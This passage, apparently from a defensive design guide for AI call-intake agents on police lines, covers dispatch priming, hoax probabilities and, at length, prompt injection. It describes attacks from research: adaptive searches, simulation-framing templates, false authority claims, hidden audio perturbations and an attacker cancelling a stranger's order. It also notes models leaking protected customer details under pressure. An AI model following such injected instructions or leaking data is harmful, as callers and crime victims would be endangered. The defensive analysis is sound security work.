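The best evidence that f can be much smaller than F comes from research on dispatch priming, the effect of information that officers receive before they arrive. Taylor (2019), in *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force*, tested 306 serving officers in a firearms simulator. Police1's *How ‘dispatch priming’ can drive some disastrous shooting decisions* describes the design. Every officer heard about a possible trespasser looking into the windows of a house. A control group of 100 heard nothing more, while the rest heard, at random, either that he appeared to be holding a gun or that he appeared to be talking on a mobile phone. On the screen, a man then quickly pulled an object from his pocket and pointed it at the officer.

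When the object was a phone, 28% of the control group shot him, compared with 62% of officers who had heard about a gun and 6% of those who had heard about a phone. When the object was a gun, every officer fired, but Taylor observed anecdotally that those who expected a phone fired much later. Such a delay is the kind of danger that m has to cover.

Taylor did not test the effect of warning officers that a report of a gun was unconfirmed. Johnson, Cesario and Pleskac came closer in *How Prior Information and Police Experience Impact Decisions to Shoot* (2018). They told 51 officers and 102 students that information about weapons would usually, but not always, be correct. It was right 75% of the time. Participants had 650 milliseconds to press "shoot" or "don't shoot" at a photograph. They chose wrongly for 20.2% of unarmed targets after a message that the man was armed, and for 14.7% when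 the message did not mention a weapon. The explicit caution may partly explain why this gap is far smaller than Taylor's, but so may the artificial task, in which participants judged a series of photographs and learned after each one whether they had been right.

*Virtual Reality Law Enforcement Training Demonstration* reports no significant priming effect among 77 volunteers at a policing conference, about half of whom worked outside law enforcement. A sample that small could easily miss a moderate effect, so the null result weakens Taylor's result only a little.

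In *Lights and Sirens* (2022), Jessica Gillooly, a researcher who has also worked as a 911 call-taker, analysed 20,764 calls about mental health crises and public assaults at a centre in southeast Michigan. Chance largely determined which call-taker answered, so alarmist and calmer call-takers received similar calls, and Gillooly could separate the effect of a "high priority" label from the seriousness of the incident. According to a summary by the Council on Criminal Justice (2024), the label made officers about 42 percentage points more likely to code the call as high priority after seeing the scene. Officers were six times as likely to give a mental health call that code if an alarmist call-taker had classified it, and twice as likely for an assault.

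The study measured how officers coded the calls, not whether they used force. Some of the effect may reflect differences at the scene, since officers who hurry are more likely to arrive while a fight is still going on. Even so, the results from the simulator and the Michigan calls agree, and together they are good reason to treat the wording of an incident record as part of the response.

A caller's doubts can be lost before they reach the officer. In *How 911 callers and call-takers impact police encounters with the public*, Gillooly (2020) examined the recordings behind the 2009 arrest of the Harvard professor Henry Louis Gates Jr. at his own home. The caller said she didn't know what was happening, mentioned two suitcases and suggested twice that the men she was reporting might live there. When the call-taker asked whether they were breaking in, she would not say that they were. But the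 dispatcher announced a possible break-in by two suspects, and the sergeant drove the wrong way down a one-way street to get there. Similarly, before a police officer shot 12-year-old Tamir Rice in Cleveland, a caller said the gun was "probably fake", but the dispatcher did not pass that on.

Gillooly proposes a box in the dispatch software that call-takers can tick when a caller is unsure. An intake agent can do more, because it has the transcript. It should write "one caller reports a gun, unconfirmed" instead of "armed man", and keep the caller's doubts next to the claim. It should also record the caller's certainty and its own confidence in the caller in separate fields, since a swatter will sound entirely certain.

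### Updating the probability as evidence arrives

All these thresholds depend on p, and people often estimate p badly because they look only at the call in front of them. Bayes' rule combines the call with what usually happens. It is easiest to use with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

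The odds before the evidence come from the base rate, which is how often reports of this kind turn out to be true. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the report is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the report is false. A ratio of 1 means the evidence doesn't change the odds. A teacher's name has a ratio close to 1 if anyone could find it on the school's website.

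The Educator's School Safety Network, a non-profit that collects school incidents from news reports, counted 124 false active-shooter reports at American schools in the 2024–25 school year. Riedman, in *Missing school shootings in the FBI's 2025 Active Shooter report*, counted eight real attacks at American primary and secondary schools in 2025. These counts give odds of 8 to 124, or a 6% chance, that a report is true.

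Now suppose a minute passes and nobody else calls. Real attacks usually produce many calls. More than 100 reached the 911 centre in the first minute of the 2021 shooting at Oxford High School in Michigan, according to Riedman's *What is swatting and is it getting worse?*. If, for illustration, one real attack in ten and nine hoaxes in ten produced only one call in that minute, the likelihood ratio would be 0.1/0.9, or 1/9. The odds would fall to 8 to 1,116, and the probability of a real attack to about 0.7%.

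A school attack can kill many people, so M has to be larger than in the earlier numbers, under which nobody would go. With M at 1,000, m at 100 and the other costs unchanged, a full response is best above about 4% and a warned response between 0.1% and 4%. The silent minute then changes a full response to a warned one rather than cancelling it. If locking down a large school raises F to 20 and f to 4, the warned response is already the best choice at 6%.

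Riedman goes much further and puts the chance of a hoax at 99.999999% when only one person calls. If the odds of a real attack start at 8 to 124, a single call would have to be more than six million times as likely in a hoax as in a real attack to justify that figure, and nobody has data that could support such a ratio.

The base rate in the example is also uncertain. It combines a school year with a calendar year, and the Network's count omits hoaxes that never made the news. Using the Network's count of 446 false reports for 2022–23 would put the starting probability under 2%. Using the FBI's stricter count of real attacks would also lower it. An operator should work with a range, estimate it from the outcomes of its own calls and update it during a wave of hoaxes.

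Likelihood ratios are also wrong when someone counts the same evidence twice. Three correct details from one school website are one piece of evidence, and so are two calls from the same hoaxer. The ratios also change over time, because a swatter who learns that single calls arouse suspicion can make a second one.

### When a check is worth the delay

A check is a step that could change p, such as phoning the school. Its value is the expected cost it saves, minus the cost of any delay it causes. It can reduce the expected cost only if at least one possible result would change the response. Pauker and Kassirer made the same point about medical tests, using two thresholds for the probability of disease. A doctor should withhold treatment without testing below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and test only between the two.

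Suppose there are 1,000 reports of violence at business premises, each with a 20% chance of being true, and the original costs apply (M = 100, F = 5, m = 10, f = 1). Without a check, the warned response is best and costs 2,800 in total. Now suppose a supervisor phones the premises each time, and staff say that all is well in 80% of the hoaxes. They also say so in 5% of the real emergencies, because someone at the front desk may not know what is happening upstairs.

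- Staff give a reassuring answer in 650 cases, of which 10 are real. A warned response is still best, and costs 740.
- In the other 350 cases staff report trouble or nobody answers, and 190 are real. A full response is now best, and costs 800.

The total is 1,540, so the check saves 1,260, or 1.26 per report. Suppose responders wait for the answer and each minute of waiting adds 5 to the cost of a real emergency. Since one report in five is real, the delay adds an average of 1 per report for each minute. A two-minute call would therefore add 2 per report, which is more than the check saves. Almost all of the saving remains if officers set off at once with a warning and the supervisor phones while they drive, as long as they get the answer before they reach the door. Checks on grave reports should therefore run while help is on its way.

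Riedman recommends a similar procedure for schools. The first officers go to the school, a supervisor phones it and assumes the worst if nobody answers, and the police cancel the response if everything is normal. With the numbers above, cancelling after a reassuring answer would be a mistake, because the ten missed emergencies would cost 1,000, compared with 740 for continuing with caution. If staff overlooked only 1% of real emergencies, cancelling would be right. The choice depends on how reliably the person who answers would know about an attack, and the supervisor can ask them about that.

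Checks should come before action when a delay does little harm, as with a claim for a damaged car or a request for someone's records. They can also come first when almost no calls are real. An older guide, the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Responses to the Problem of Misuse and Abuse of 911*, reports that only about 25 of more than 14,000 daily mobile calls to the UK's 999 line were emergencies, mainly because phones dialled by accident. An automated message asked silent callers to press 5 twice if they needed help. In a similar five-week trial in California, the average wait for a dispatcher fell from 93 seconds to eight. Even this brief check could fail someone who couldn't respond during an attack. Representatives of deaf people also objected that the Californian system did not suit their needs, and the Highway Patrol abandoned it.

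### Who decides what each error costs

Data can improve the estimates of p, but F and M also depend on how much one person's harm counts against another's. In medicine, the patient usually bears both the disease and the side effects. Djulbegovic and colleagues therefore add a term for how heavily the patient weighs the harm of treatment, and the threshold rises or falls with it. When a hoax leads police to surround a family's home, the family bears most of F but cannot take part in the decision.

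The people who do decide have reasons to set F too low. Gillooly found that training exercises teach call-takers to prefer an excessive response to an inadequate one, and to give officers' safety far more weight than the safety of the person the call is about. Call-takers risk discipline and a lawsuit if they underestimate an incident, but they seldom hear about the ones they overestimate, although Gillooly cites studies in which officers downgraded between 20% and 40% of crime calls at some centres once they arrived.

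This bias has little effect on whether the agency sends a team, but it strongly affects how the team arrives. Suppose an agency counts harm to the household at half its value, so that F is 2.5 and f is 0.5. The point at which a full response replaces a warned one falls from 29% to 17%. The agency then sends an unwarned armed team in response to every report between those figures, only because it undercounted the harm to people who were not on the call.

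F should also include harm beyond the household. Gillooly (2019) points out that officers who speed to a call endanger drivers and pedestrians. Riedman reports that during hoaxes, officers in Massachusetts and Colorado accidentally fired their guns inside occupied schools, and officers in Michigan rammed a school's front door with a car. He roughly estimates that police responses to school hoaxes cost at least $82 million in 2023. He also argues that big responses encourage more hoaxes. If he is right, F should include some of the harm to victims of later hoaxes.

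Elected officials or a civilian oversight body are best placed to set these weights, after hearing from the police and from people whom swatters have targeted. They can state how many unwarranted armed responses they would accept to prevent one missed emergency, and give a separate number for unwarranted cautious visits, without putting a price on a life. Publishing these numbers would let residents object before something goes wrong.

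Without such a decision, the weights depend on who or what classifies the call. In an earlier version of *Lights and Sirens*, Gillooly found that the most alarmist call-takers gave the same types of call high priority 30 percentage points more often than the least alarmist did. An agent could remove this variation, but badly chosen weights would affect every call it takes.

A language model can also apply different weights to different people. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models pairs of call transcripts that differed only in a cue about religion, gender or race, and asked for one of five priority levels. Across 19,800 answers, the cues changed the priority mainly when the seriousness of the incident was unclear. Cues that someone was Muslim had the largest effect. The thresholds matter most for doubtful calls,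 so an operator should run paired tests like these on its own agent. It should also keep F and M in ordinary software outside the model, where the people who set them can see and change them.

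## Keeping callers' words from becoming instructions

A caller cannot rewrite thresholds that sit in ordinary software. But the software applies those thresholds to facts that the language model supplies, such as the type of incident or whether someone has withdrawn a report, so a caller who can give the model instructions can still change what happens. Developers have tried to prevent this by marking untrusted text, training models to resist instructions inside it, and screening it with a second model. These defences stop many careless attacks, and the newest models resist injected instructions far better than those of 2025, but attackers who keep adapting still get through.

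### Why a model can mistake speech for a command

A language model receives the operator's instructions, the caller's words and any tool results as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and it processes them all in the same way. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) explain in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* that only the special markers showing where each part begins distinguish them. The model therefore has to learn in training to treat words after one marker as orders and words after another as something else. It learns this as a strong habit, but the right wording can break it.

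Telephone engineers once had the same problem, according to Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024). In the 1960s, anyone who played a 2,600 Hz tone into an AT&T pay phone could make free calls, because the network carried its control signals on the same line as people's voices. A toy whistle from a cereal box made the right sound. AT&T could change the tones or make them more complicated, but the weakness remained as long as voices and control signals shared a line. Signaling System 7, a 1980s standard, moved the control signals to a separate channel, so sounds made by callers no longer worked as commands.

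Nobody has found an equivalent for language models, which are useful largely because their input changes what they do. To take a report well, an agent has to follow some directions from callers, such as requests to speak Spanish, repeat a question or correct a street name.

Teaching a model to recognise attacks doesn't solve the problem either. Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentVisor* that agents could often identify an injection when asked about it directly, but still followed injected instructions while using tools.

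### Direct, indirect and stored injection

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) traces the distinction between direct and indirect injection to Perez and Ribeiro (2022) and Greshake and colleagues (2023). On a public line, a direct injection comes from the caller, who hears each answer and can reword the attempt until the call ends.

An indirect injection might arrive in a photograph, an emailed document or a web page that the agent opens to check a shop's address. The sender may be honest. For example, a resident could forward a threatening letter without noticing that its author had added an instruction for the police force's software.

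An injected instruction can also be stored and affect a different model later. The agent writes a caller's words into an incident record, and another model reads them, possibly days afterwards, to summarise the incident, look for duplicates or answer a question about the case. The first agent may have worked perfectly, since its job was to record what the caller said. But the second model reads the instruction in an official record, and may have access to tools that nobody would give to an agent on the public line.

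In one scenario that Dziemian and colleagues tested, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a marketing email contains a planted instruction to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the assistant complies, the user sees a normal summary and misses the deadline. If the assistant were summarising a queue of incident reports, a sentence planted in one report could hide another in the same way.

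To reduce this risk, an operator can keep the caller's exact words in a separate field, labelled with their source, and have every later model treat that field as untrusted. Any summary of those words needs the same label, because a model that summarises an injected instruction may repeat it in tidier language.

### Marking untrusted text

Spotlighting, a technique from 2024, adds markers to separate trusted from untrusted text and tells the model which to follow. In an intake agent, the software could mark everything the caller says, and the system prompt could explain that marked text is a statement to record. Another technique, prompt sandwiching, repeats the trusted task after the untrusted text so that the model reads it again before acting. Both are easy to add to an existing model. Both rely on the assumption that injections succeed by distracting the model from its task, and that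 a clearer task will prevent this.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested both defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated email, banking, travel and office chat, and some of the material they read contains injections. AgentDojo's own fixed attacks succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time, but the researchers' automated search, which kept revising its attacks against each defence, succeeded more than 95% of the time.

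Attackers often presented the harmful action as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the task doesn't help against this, because the harmful step looks like part of the task. A caller could try the same thing by inventing a police procedure.

Marking text can also make an agent worse at its job. Ying and colleagues found that, with no attack under way, spotlighting reduced the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks completed from 85% to 62.5%. But it stopped most simple attacks. In a separate test of seven kinds of fixed direct injection, success rates were between 0% and about 7% with spotlighting, compared with 83% to 97% without a defence. An operator could reasonably use spotlighting against people who copy attacks from the internet, if tests on the operator's own calls show no similar loss of quality.

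### Training models to rank instructions

Developers can also train the model to give instructions from some sources priority over others. In an instruction hierarchy, the operator's instructions outrank the user's, and the user's outrank anything that arrives through a tool. StruQ and SecAlign, two research methods with a similar aim, train a model on examples in which the data it has to process contains an attack, so that the model learns to continue with its original task.

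This training works only if resistance to known attacks also protects a model from new ones, which it did not do in tests by Nasr and colleagues. Their attacker got a model trained with StruQ to produce a chosen phrase in every case they tried, usually by imitating the operator's instructions. Against Meta SecAlign, a later version of SecAlign, attack success rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with an adaptive search.

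Researchers had already seen this with image recognition, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed. Continually generating new attacks against the latest version of the model during training did help, but only against the kinds of attack used.

OpenAI has since applied this idea to prompt injection on a large scale. *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to attack other models. GPT-Red earned a reward when an attack worked, while the defending models earned one for resisting it and finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks, and OpenAI then used those attacks to train its GPT-5.6 models. One type of attack, which imitates the model's own reasoning, succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. The reward for finishing the task matters for an intake agent,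 because without it a model could learn to resist attacks by refusing more requests, including real reports.

### Why ranking helps an intake agent less

An email assistant works for the owner of the inbox, and most attacks come from strangers who write to that person, so ranking the owner's instructions above the content of emails separates the owner from attackers fairly well. On a public line, the caller is the user and may also be the attacker. If the operator has the agent treat callers' words only as data, the agent may ignore reasonable requests, but if callers rank as users, attackers do too.

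Ranking the operator's instructions above the caller's still helps when the two conflict. If the system prompt requires an address, a well-trained model should keep asking for one even if the caller tells it to stop. But many harmful requests don't contradict the operator's instructions. For example, a police force may let people withdraw their own reports. If an abuser poses as the victim and asks to withdraw her report, his request appears to follow that rule, and the agent can stop him only by finding out who is calling.

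Some defences designed for personal assistants are much less useful for the same reason. MELON, which Nasr and colleagues tested, runs the agent twice, the second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the user's request can't have caused it, so MELON flags an injection in the material. If the injection is in the caller's own words, replacing them also removes the attack, so the comparison detects nothing. Even with indirect injection, which MELON is designed to detect, the automated search succeeded 76% of the time, and 95% when the attacker knew how the defence worked.

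AgentVisor, the defence that Ying and colleagues propose, has a similar limit. A second model checks each tool call before the agent makes it. This model never receives raw documents or web pages, so text hidden in them can't influence it directly. But it does receive the user's request, and one of its checks is whether the tool call matches what the user wants. A tool call that a hostile caller asked for would easily pass that check. The other check, which compares the tool with the role the operator has given the agent, is more useful on a public line.

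The system prompt can reduce the ambiguity by listing the few instructions the agent may take from callers, such as to change language, repeat a question, correct the caller's own report or transfer the caller to a person. The agent should record everything else as part of the caller's account. The prompt should also state that nobody on the public line has staff powers. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a 2026 commentary on the documentation for two Anthropic models, lists "accepting unverifiable claims of authorization" as a relative weakness of Mythos 5.1. The false claim of authority that got past a filter in the SentryBench tests relied on the same weakness. The model may still break these rules, but they give testers a clear standard for judging its behaviour.

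### Screening with a second model

A detector is a separate, usually small model that reads incoming text and blocks or flags anything that looks like an attack. Developers typically train it on ordinary requests and known injections, assuming that the two look different.

However, many successful attacks look ordinary. Some of those Nasr and colleagues found read like routine notes about company policy. Their search succeeded more than 90% of the time against three detectors (Protect AI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor) and 71% of the time against a fourth, PIGuard. The search had access to each detector's confidence score, which a caller would not have. But human attackers, who had less information, also got 123 injections past the detectors at the strictest setting.

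Stricter detector settings catch more attacks but also block more innocent text. Ying and colleagues found that the Protect AI detector both missed attacks and blocked innocent text. Between 82% and 97% of fixed direct attacks still succeeded with the detector in place. In their AgentDojo test without attacks, the detector cut the share of tasks agents completed from 85% to 40%.

On a line that takes emergencies, every innocent call that a detector blocks could be a missed emergency. Frightened people often speak in commands, such as "stop asking questions and send someone", and a detector trained on office text might flag them as attackers. So a flag should never end a call or lower its priority. It can bring in a human sooner, or remove the agent's access to other people's records for the rest of the call.

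Data Sentinel checks incoming text by asking a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring that text. If the model fails, Data Sentinel treats the text as an attack. Nasr and colleagues got past it every time with text that let the model repeat the word but then redefined its real task. In their example, a model that should have judged the mood of a message classified it as spam or normal instead. A caller might be able to attack an intake agent in a similar way by persuading it that "urgent" meant something different.

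### What happens when attackers adapt

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences, including some against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get forbidden content out of a model. The developers of most of these defences had reported near-zero success rates for attackers. The researchers tried attacks, scored the results and revised the most promising versions. They automated this process with several methods and also ran a competition with more than 500 people. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human attackers together succeeded in all of them.

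These figures show that attackers can break the defences, but they don't measure how often a caller would. The researchers used plenty of computing power and sometimes had information that no member of the public would have. A caller hears only the agent's reply, and a long series of strange calls might attract attention.

However, an attacker can practise on a copy of the agent. OpenAI tested GPT-Red on an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a simulated copy, where it could see which tools the agent used. It then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals. It cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, got the agent to order an item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order. Cancelling a stranger's order is worryingly similar to closing a stranger's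 police report. Anyone who knows which model an intake agent uses could build a rough copy and practise in the same way.

Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition on indirect prompt injection. 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent take a harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, leave no sign of it in the agent's reply. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents that used tools were more vulnerable overall than those that wrote code or operated a computer through its screen.

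Despite the low rate for Claude Opus 4.5, attackers broke it in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. Successes against each model rose roughly in line with attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas. The researchers took 44 attacks that had beaten Opus and tried them on the other models, where between 44% and 81% worked, depending on the model. One template, in which the attacker told the agent that it was inside a simulation, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A police force therefore can't assume an attack is harmless just because someone developed it for a different product.

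The attackers had some advantages over a caller, since they could see the earlier conversation and knew exactly which tool call they needed. But each attack had to work in one turn, whereas a caller can build a story over several minutes and react to each answer. The researchers did not test this, so their attack success rates are not an upper limit for a telephone conversation.

The study by Hofer and colleagues suggests that attacks written in ordinary sentences are more likely to work in speech than strings of gibberish. They compared two automated attack methods on 80 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal. GCG uses the model's internal workings to find strings of tokens that trigger the chosen behaviour, and these usually look like gibberish. TAP has one language model write attacks in ordinary sentences and improve them after each failure. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model,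 TAP succeeded about 45% of the time and GCG about 24%. A speech recogniser would probably garble GCG's strings, but a caller could read TAP's sentences aloud.

TAP succeeded against GPT-5 less than 5% of the time, but at least one of four separately developed attacks worked on up to 30% of the pairs. Crude claims of authority mostly failed, and the attacks that worked tended to fit what the user had already asked the agent to do. Attacks that TAP had developed for general use on email, banking and office chat never worked on GPT-5 in the travel tasks, which the researchers had held back. An attacker may therefore need to learn how a particular intake agent works before general tricks succeed.

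### How much the 2026 models have improved

The models in those tests are at least about a year old, and the latest ones are much harder to attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for the company's September model, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives some of the earlier figures.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
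|---|---|---|
| Direct attacks that succeeded | About 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Indirect attacks that succeeded | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| Chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, on a benchmark from the company Gray Swan | 27.0% | 8.5% |

The first two rows come from OpenAI's own tests, which use GPT-Red. OpenAI trained both models to resist GPT-Red, so a different attacker might do better. The last row is a useful check because Gray Swan took its 1,810 attacks from public competitions held in early 2026. Those attacks were strong and the figure covers repeated attempts, which helps explain why it is much higher than the others. All three rows show a large improvement between the two models.

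Other developers have also made progress. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model had the best result so far on a Gray Swan injection benchmark. Attackers are improving too. In a copy of the competition by Dziemian and colleagues, GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. Nine months earlier, people had beaten the automated search in the study by Nasr and colleagues. The two comparisons used different models and scenarios, but it would be unwise to assume that a good attack requires a skilled person.

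A small success rate can still matter if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At the indirect rate for GPT-6 Astra (p = 0.0021), an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 330 attempts. At the direct rate of 0.0001, it would take about 6,900. These figures assume that attempts are independent, but real attackers learn from failures, and some goals are much easier than others. A typical caller is also far less skilled than GPT-Red. Still, because repeated attempts raise the chance of success, an operator should limit them as well as choose a resistant model.

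It also shows that direct injection, which a caller can attempt by speaking, is now the hardest kind to carry out against the best models. An operator using one of these models should worry more about false statements that break no rule, and about text that reaches the model through attachments and old records. Intake agents may run on older or smaller models, which cost less and answer faster, so a buyer should ask which model a product uses and how it performed in tests like these.

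New results will keep changing what is known about these attacks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that Gray Swan had repeated its competition several times by August 2026 and has since opened a three-week public contest with prizes for attacks on working products. Dziemian and colleagues argue that better training won't be enough and that developers also need to restrict what an agent can do after it reads untrusted text, as designs such as CaMeL do.

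### Instructions hidden in sound

The agents described so far use a separate speech recogniser, so the language model receives only text. An audio-language model processes sound directly, which makes conversation quicker and preserves information that a transcript loses, such as tone of voice or background sounds. But it also means that sound can influence the model without leaving any words in a transcript.

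Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, used a program to make small changes to recordings of speech, music and other sounds until a model responded with a sentence the researchers had chosen. If the sentence said that the model would send an email, for example, the model often went on to send it. The program made the changes resemble the echo of a room so that people would find them hard to notice. It prepared each recording using 100 user requests, and the researchers then tested the recording with 100 new ones.

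Across 13 models, the recordings' average success rate ranged from 79% to 96%, depending on the kind of misbehaviour. Some recordings made a model use tools without permission. Others made it refuse a request or claim that it could not hear, which on a police line could mean a missed emergency. Recordings that had worked on freely available models also made three commercial voice agents from Microsoft and Mistral AI misuse their tools, in 58%, 65% and 41% of trials.

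The study assumes that the attacker tampers with a recording that someone else gives to the model, and has full access to that model or a closely related one. A hostile caller has less need for such a complicated method because he can talk to the agent directly. It would appeal to him mainly because staff who reviewed the transcript would find an ordinary conversation and no explanation for what the agent did. An honest caller could also deliver the attack by accident, perhaps by playing the agent a tampered voicemail as evidence.

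The researchers gave the models digital files and did not play them over a telephone line, so it is uncertain whether the hidden changes would survive a call. Telephone networks commonly cut high and low frequencies and compress speech, and either could destroy such precise changes. One test weakly suggests that they might survive. The researchers tried to detect altered recordings by filtering and resampling the audio and applying a form of speech coding related to those used in telephony. This barely helped, and they suggest that the distortion had not removed the changes. But the test did not measure whether the attack still worked. An operator that wants to use an audio-language model should first play altered recordings to it over real mobile and landline connections.

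The defences in the study were mostly weak. A warning in the prompt reduced the attacks' success rate by less than seven percentage points for most kinds of misbehaviour. A model checking its own answers for signs of injection caught only 28% of attacks. A better method, which measured how much attention the model paid to the recording compared with the user's request, caught 93% of altered recordings, but only 69% after the researchers adjusted their attack to avoid it. This method also requires access to the model's internal workings, which an operator that rents a commercial model usually does not have.

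For a public line, a separate speech recogniser is the safer choice for now. Altered sound can also make a recogniser produce false words, but they appear in the transcript, where staff can find them. However, a transcript may omit a gunshot or fail to show that the caller was whispering. A separate sound classifier could recover some of this information by choosing from a fixed list of labels. A recording might still cause the classifier to add "possible gunshot" to the record wrongly, but it could not use those labels to give the agent an instruction.

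## Limiting what a deceived agent can do

Builders can restrict the whole agent as tightly as a sound classifier with a fixed list of labels. They assume that some injections and many lies will succeed, and limit the agent's permissions so that little harm follows. In a good design, a caller can gain no more by injecting an instruction than by lying.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) state the aim more strictly in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. Once an agent has read untrusted input, that input should not be able to trigger a consequential action. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can meet this standard, and recommend agents built for one application. An intake agent has a fairly narrow job, so it is a better candidate than an office assistant that must do whatever its owner asks.

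### Giving the agent fewer powers

Least privilege means giving each part of a system only the access its job requires. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues would give an agent no more access than the user it serves, so a booking assistant could open only the calendar entries that its user could open. An anonymous caller on a public line has no right to see anyone's records, so the agent should start each call without access to them and gain access to a single record only after the caller passes an identity check. The agent's database account should enforce this limit, because a caller may get the model to ignore a limit that exists only in its prompt.

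Builders can also make the tools themselves narrower. A case-status tool could take a reference number and return one of five fixed statuses, which is much safer than a general search of police records. Builders should also consider how tools could be used together. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant that could only find and move files, but that an attacker could still use to put sensitive files on a public network drive. Similarly, an intake agent that can look up a record and send a text message could send one person's record to another person's phone.

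An agent may need to see information that it has no permission to pass on. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, tested this distinction with invented customer profiles. They asked five versions of DeepSeek and Claude to prepare a product offer by filling in a tool call. Each model could see the customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation. A memo in the same prompt claimed, with varying pressure, that the task required those details.

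Depending on the model, between 20.8% and 75% of the tool calls contained protected details. Stricter privacy instructions reduced the overall share from 66.7% to 26.7%. Under the strictest instructions, both DeepSeek versions stopped leaking, but the three Claude versions still leaked in 8 of 18 sessions. A written privacy rule therefore works on some models and not on others. These figures do not measure how often deployed agents leak, because each model had 24 sessions and the data never left the researchers' computer.

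This kind of leak can occur without appearing in the agent's reply, so a supervisor who reads only the conversation may miss it. Dong and colleagues built a checker that examines each field in a tool call before the tool runs and determines whether that detail may go to that destination for that purpose. An easier solution for most intake agents is to keep such details from the model in the first place, for example by ensuring that the case-status tool never returns the victim's address.

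### Fixed fields and fixed rules

One case study by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, which resembles an intake line, involves a medical chatbot that summarises a patient's symptoms, searches a database or asks a doctor, and then explains the answer to the patient. A patient could inject an instruction that makes the chatbot misreport what the doctor said. The designers can delete the patient's words before the model writes its explanation, but the instruction may remain in the summary of symptoms. They can delete the summary as well, but then the explanation cannot respond to anything the patient said. They can instead replace the summary with a form that has no free-text answers, so the patient has nowhere to write an instruction.

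Software can enforce such a form as the model writes by allowing only words that fit the next field. An intake agent's form might contain an incident type from a fixed list, the number of people hurt, and whether the caller reported a weapon, denied one or did not say. An address cannot come from a short list, but software can check it against the city's register and reject any that is not listed. The caller's exact words go into the separate, labelled field described earlier, where a person can read them.

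Ordinary software then calculates the priority from the form, using the operator's thresholds. An injected command to close another incident has no effect, because the form has no field for it. A caller may still trick the model into recording a weapon, but he could get the same result by saying he had seen a gun. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues make a similar point about software that screens résumés one at a time. A hidden instruction can improve the ranking of the résumé that contains it, but so can a false claim about experience.

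Fixed fields also lose information. A call will not fit the form if the caller whispers, answers cryptically or describes something the designers did not anticipate. Every important field therefore needs an "unclear" option, and the software should send the call to a person when the agent chooses it.

### Separating the part that reads from the part that acts

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns for keeping untrusted text away from an agent's decisions.

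| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a list of ready-made actions and never sees their results | Get the wrong action from the list |
| Plan then execute | The agent fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside material | Change the content of those calls, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a limited answer, and another step combines the answers | Distort the answer about the attacker's own document |
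| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another without tools reads untrusted text | Corrupt what the reading model returns |
| Code then execute | The planning model writes a program, which then handles the untrusted data | Corrupt the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's words once they have served their purpose | Influence whatever the system took from them first |

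Map-reduce would help with the queue of incident reports discussed earlier, in which a sentence planted in one report could hide another report. If a separate model reads each report and returns only a category and an urgency level, the planted sentence can affect only the entry for the report that contains it.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, combines the dual-model split with a written program and a system of labels. Suppose a supervisor asks an assistant to email an investigating officer the address from a burglary report. CaMeL would handle the request roughly as follows:

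1. The planning model reads the supervisor's request but not the report. It writes a short program that fetches the report, extracts the address and emails it to the officer.
2. Ordinary software runs the program, fetches the report and labels its text as untrusted.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the report and returns the address. The planning model never sees either of them.
4. The address keeps its label, and so does anything that the program works out from it.
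5. Before the email tool runs, the software compares the labels with the operator's policy. The policy might let text from a report go to an officer's work account and nowhere else.

An instruction hidden in the report can reach only the model without tools, so it cannot make the assistant send a second email. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for agents split in this way. An injection cannot add a tool call, but it can make the reading model give a wrong answer, which the program then uses. In one example without labels, the reading model copies notes into a reply and the program sends them. CaMeL's labels are meant to stop such leaks.

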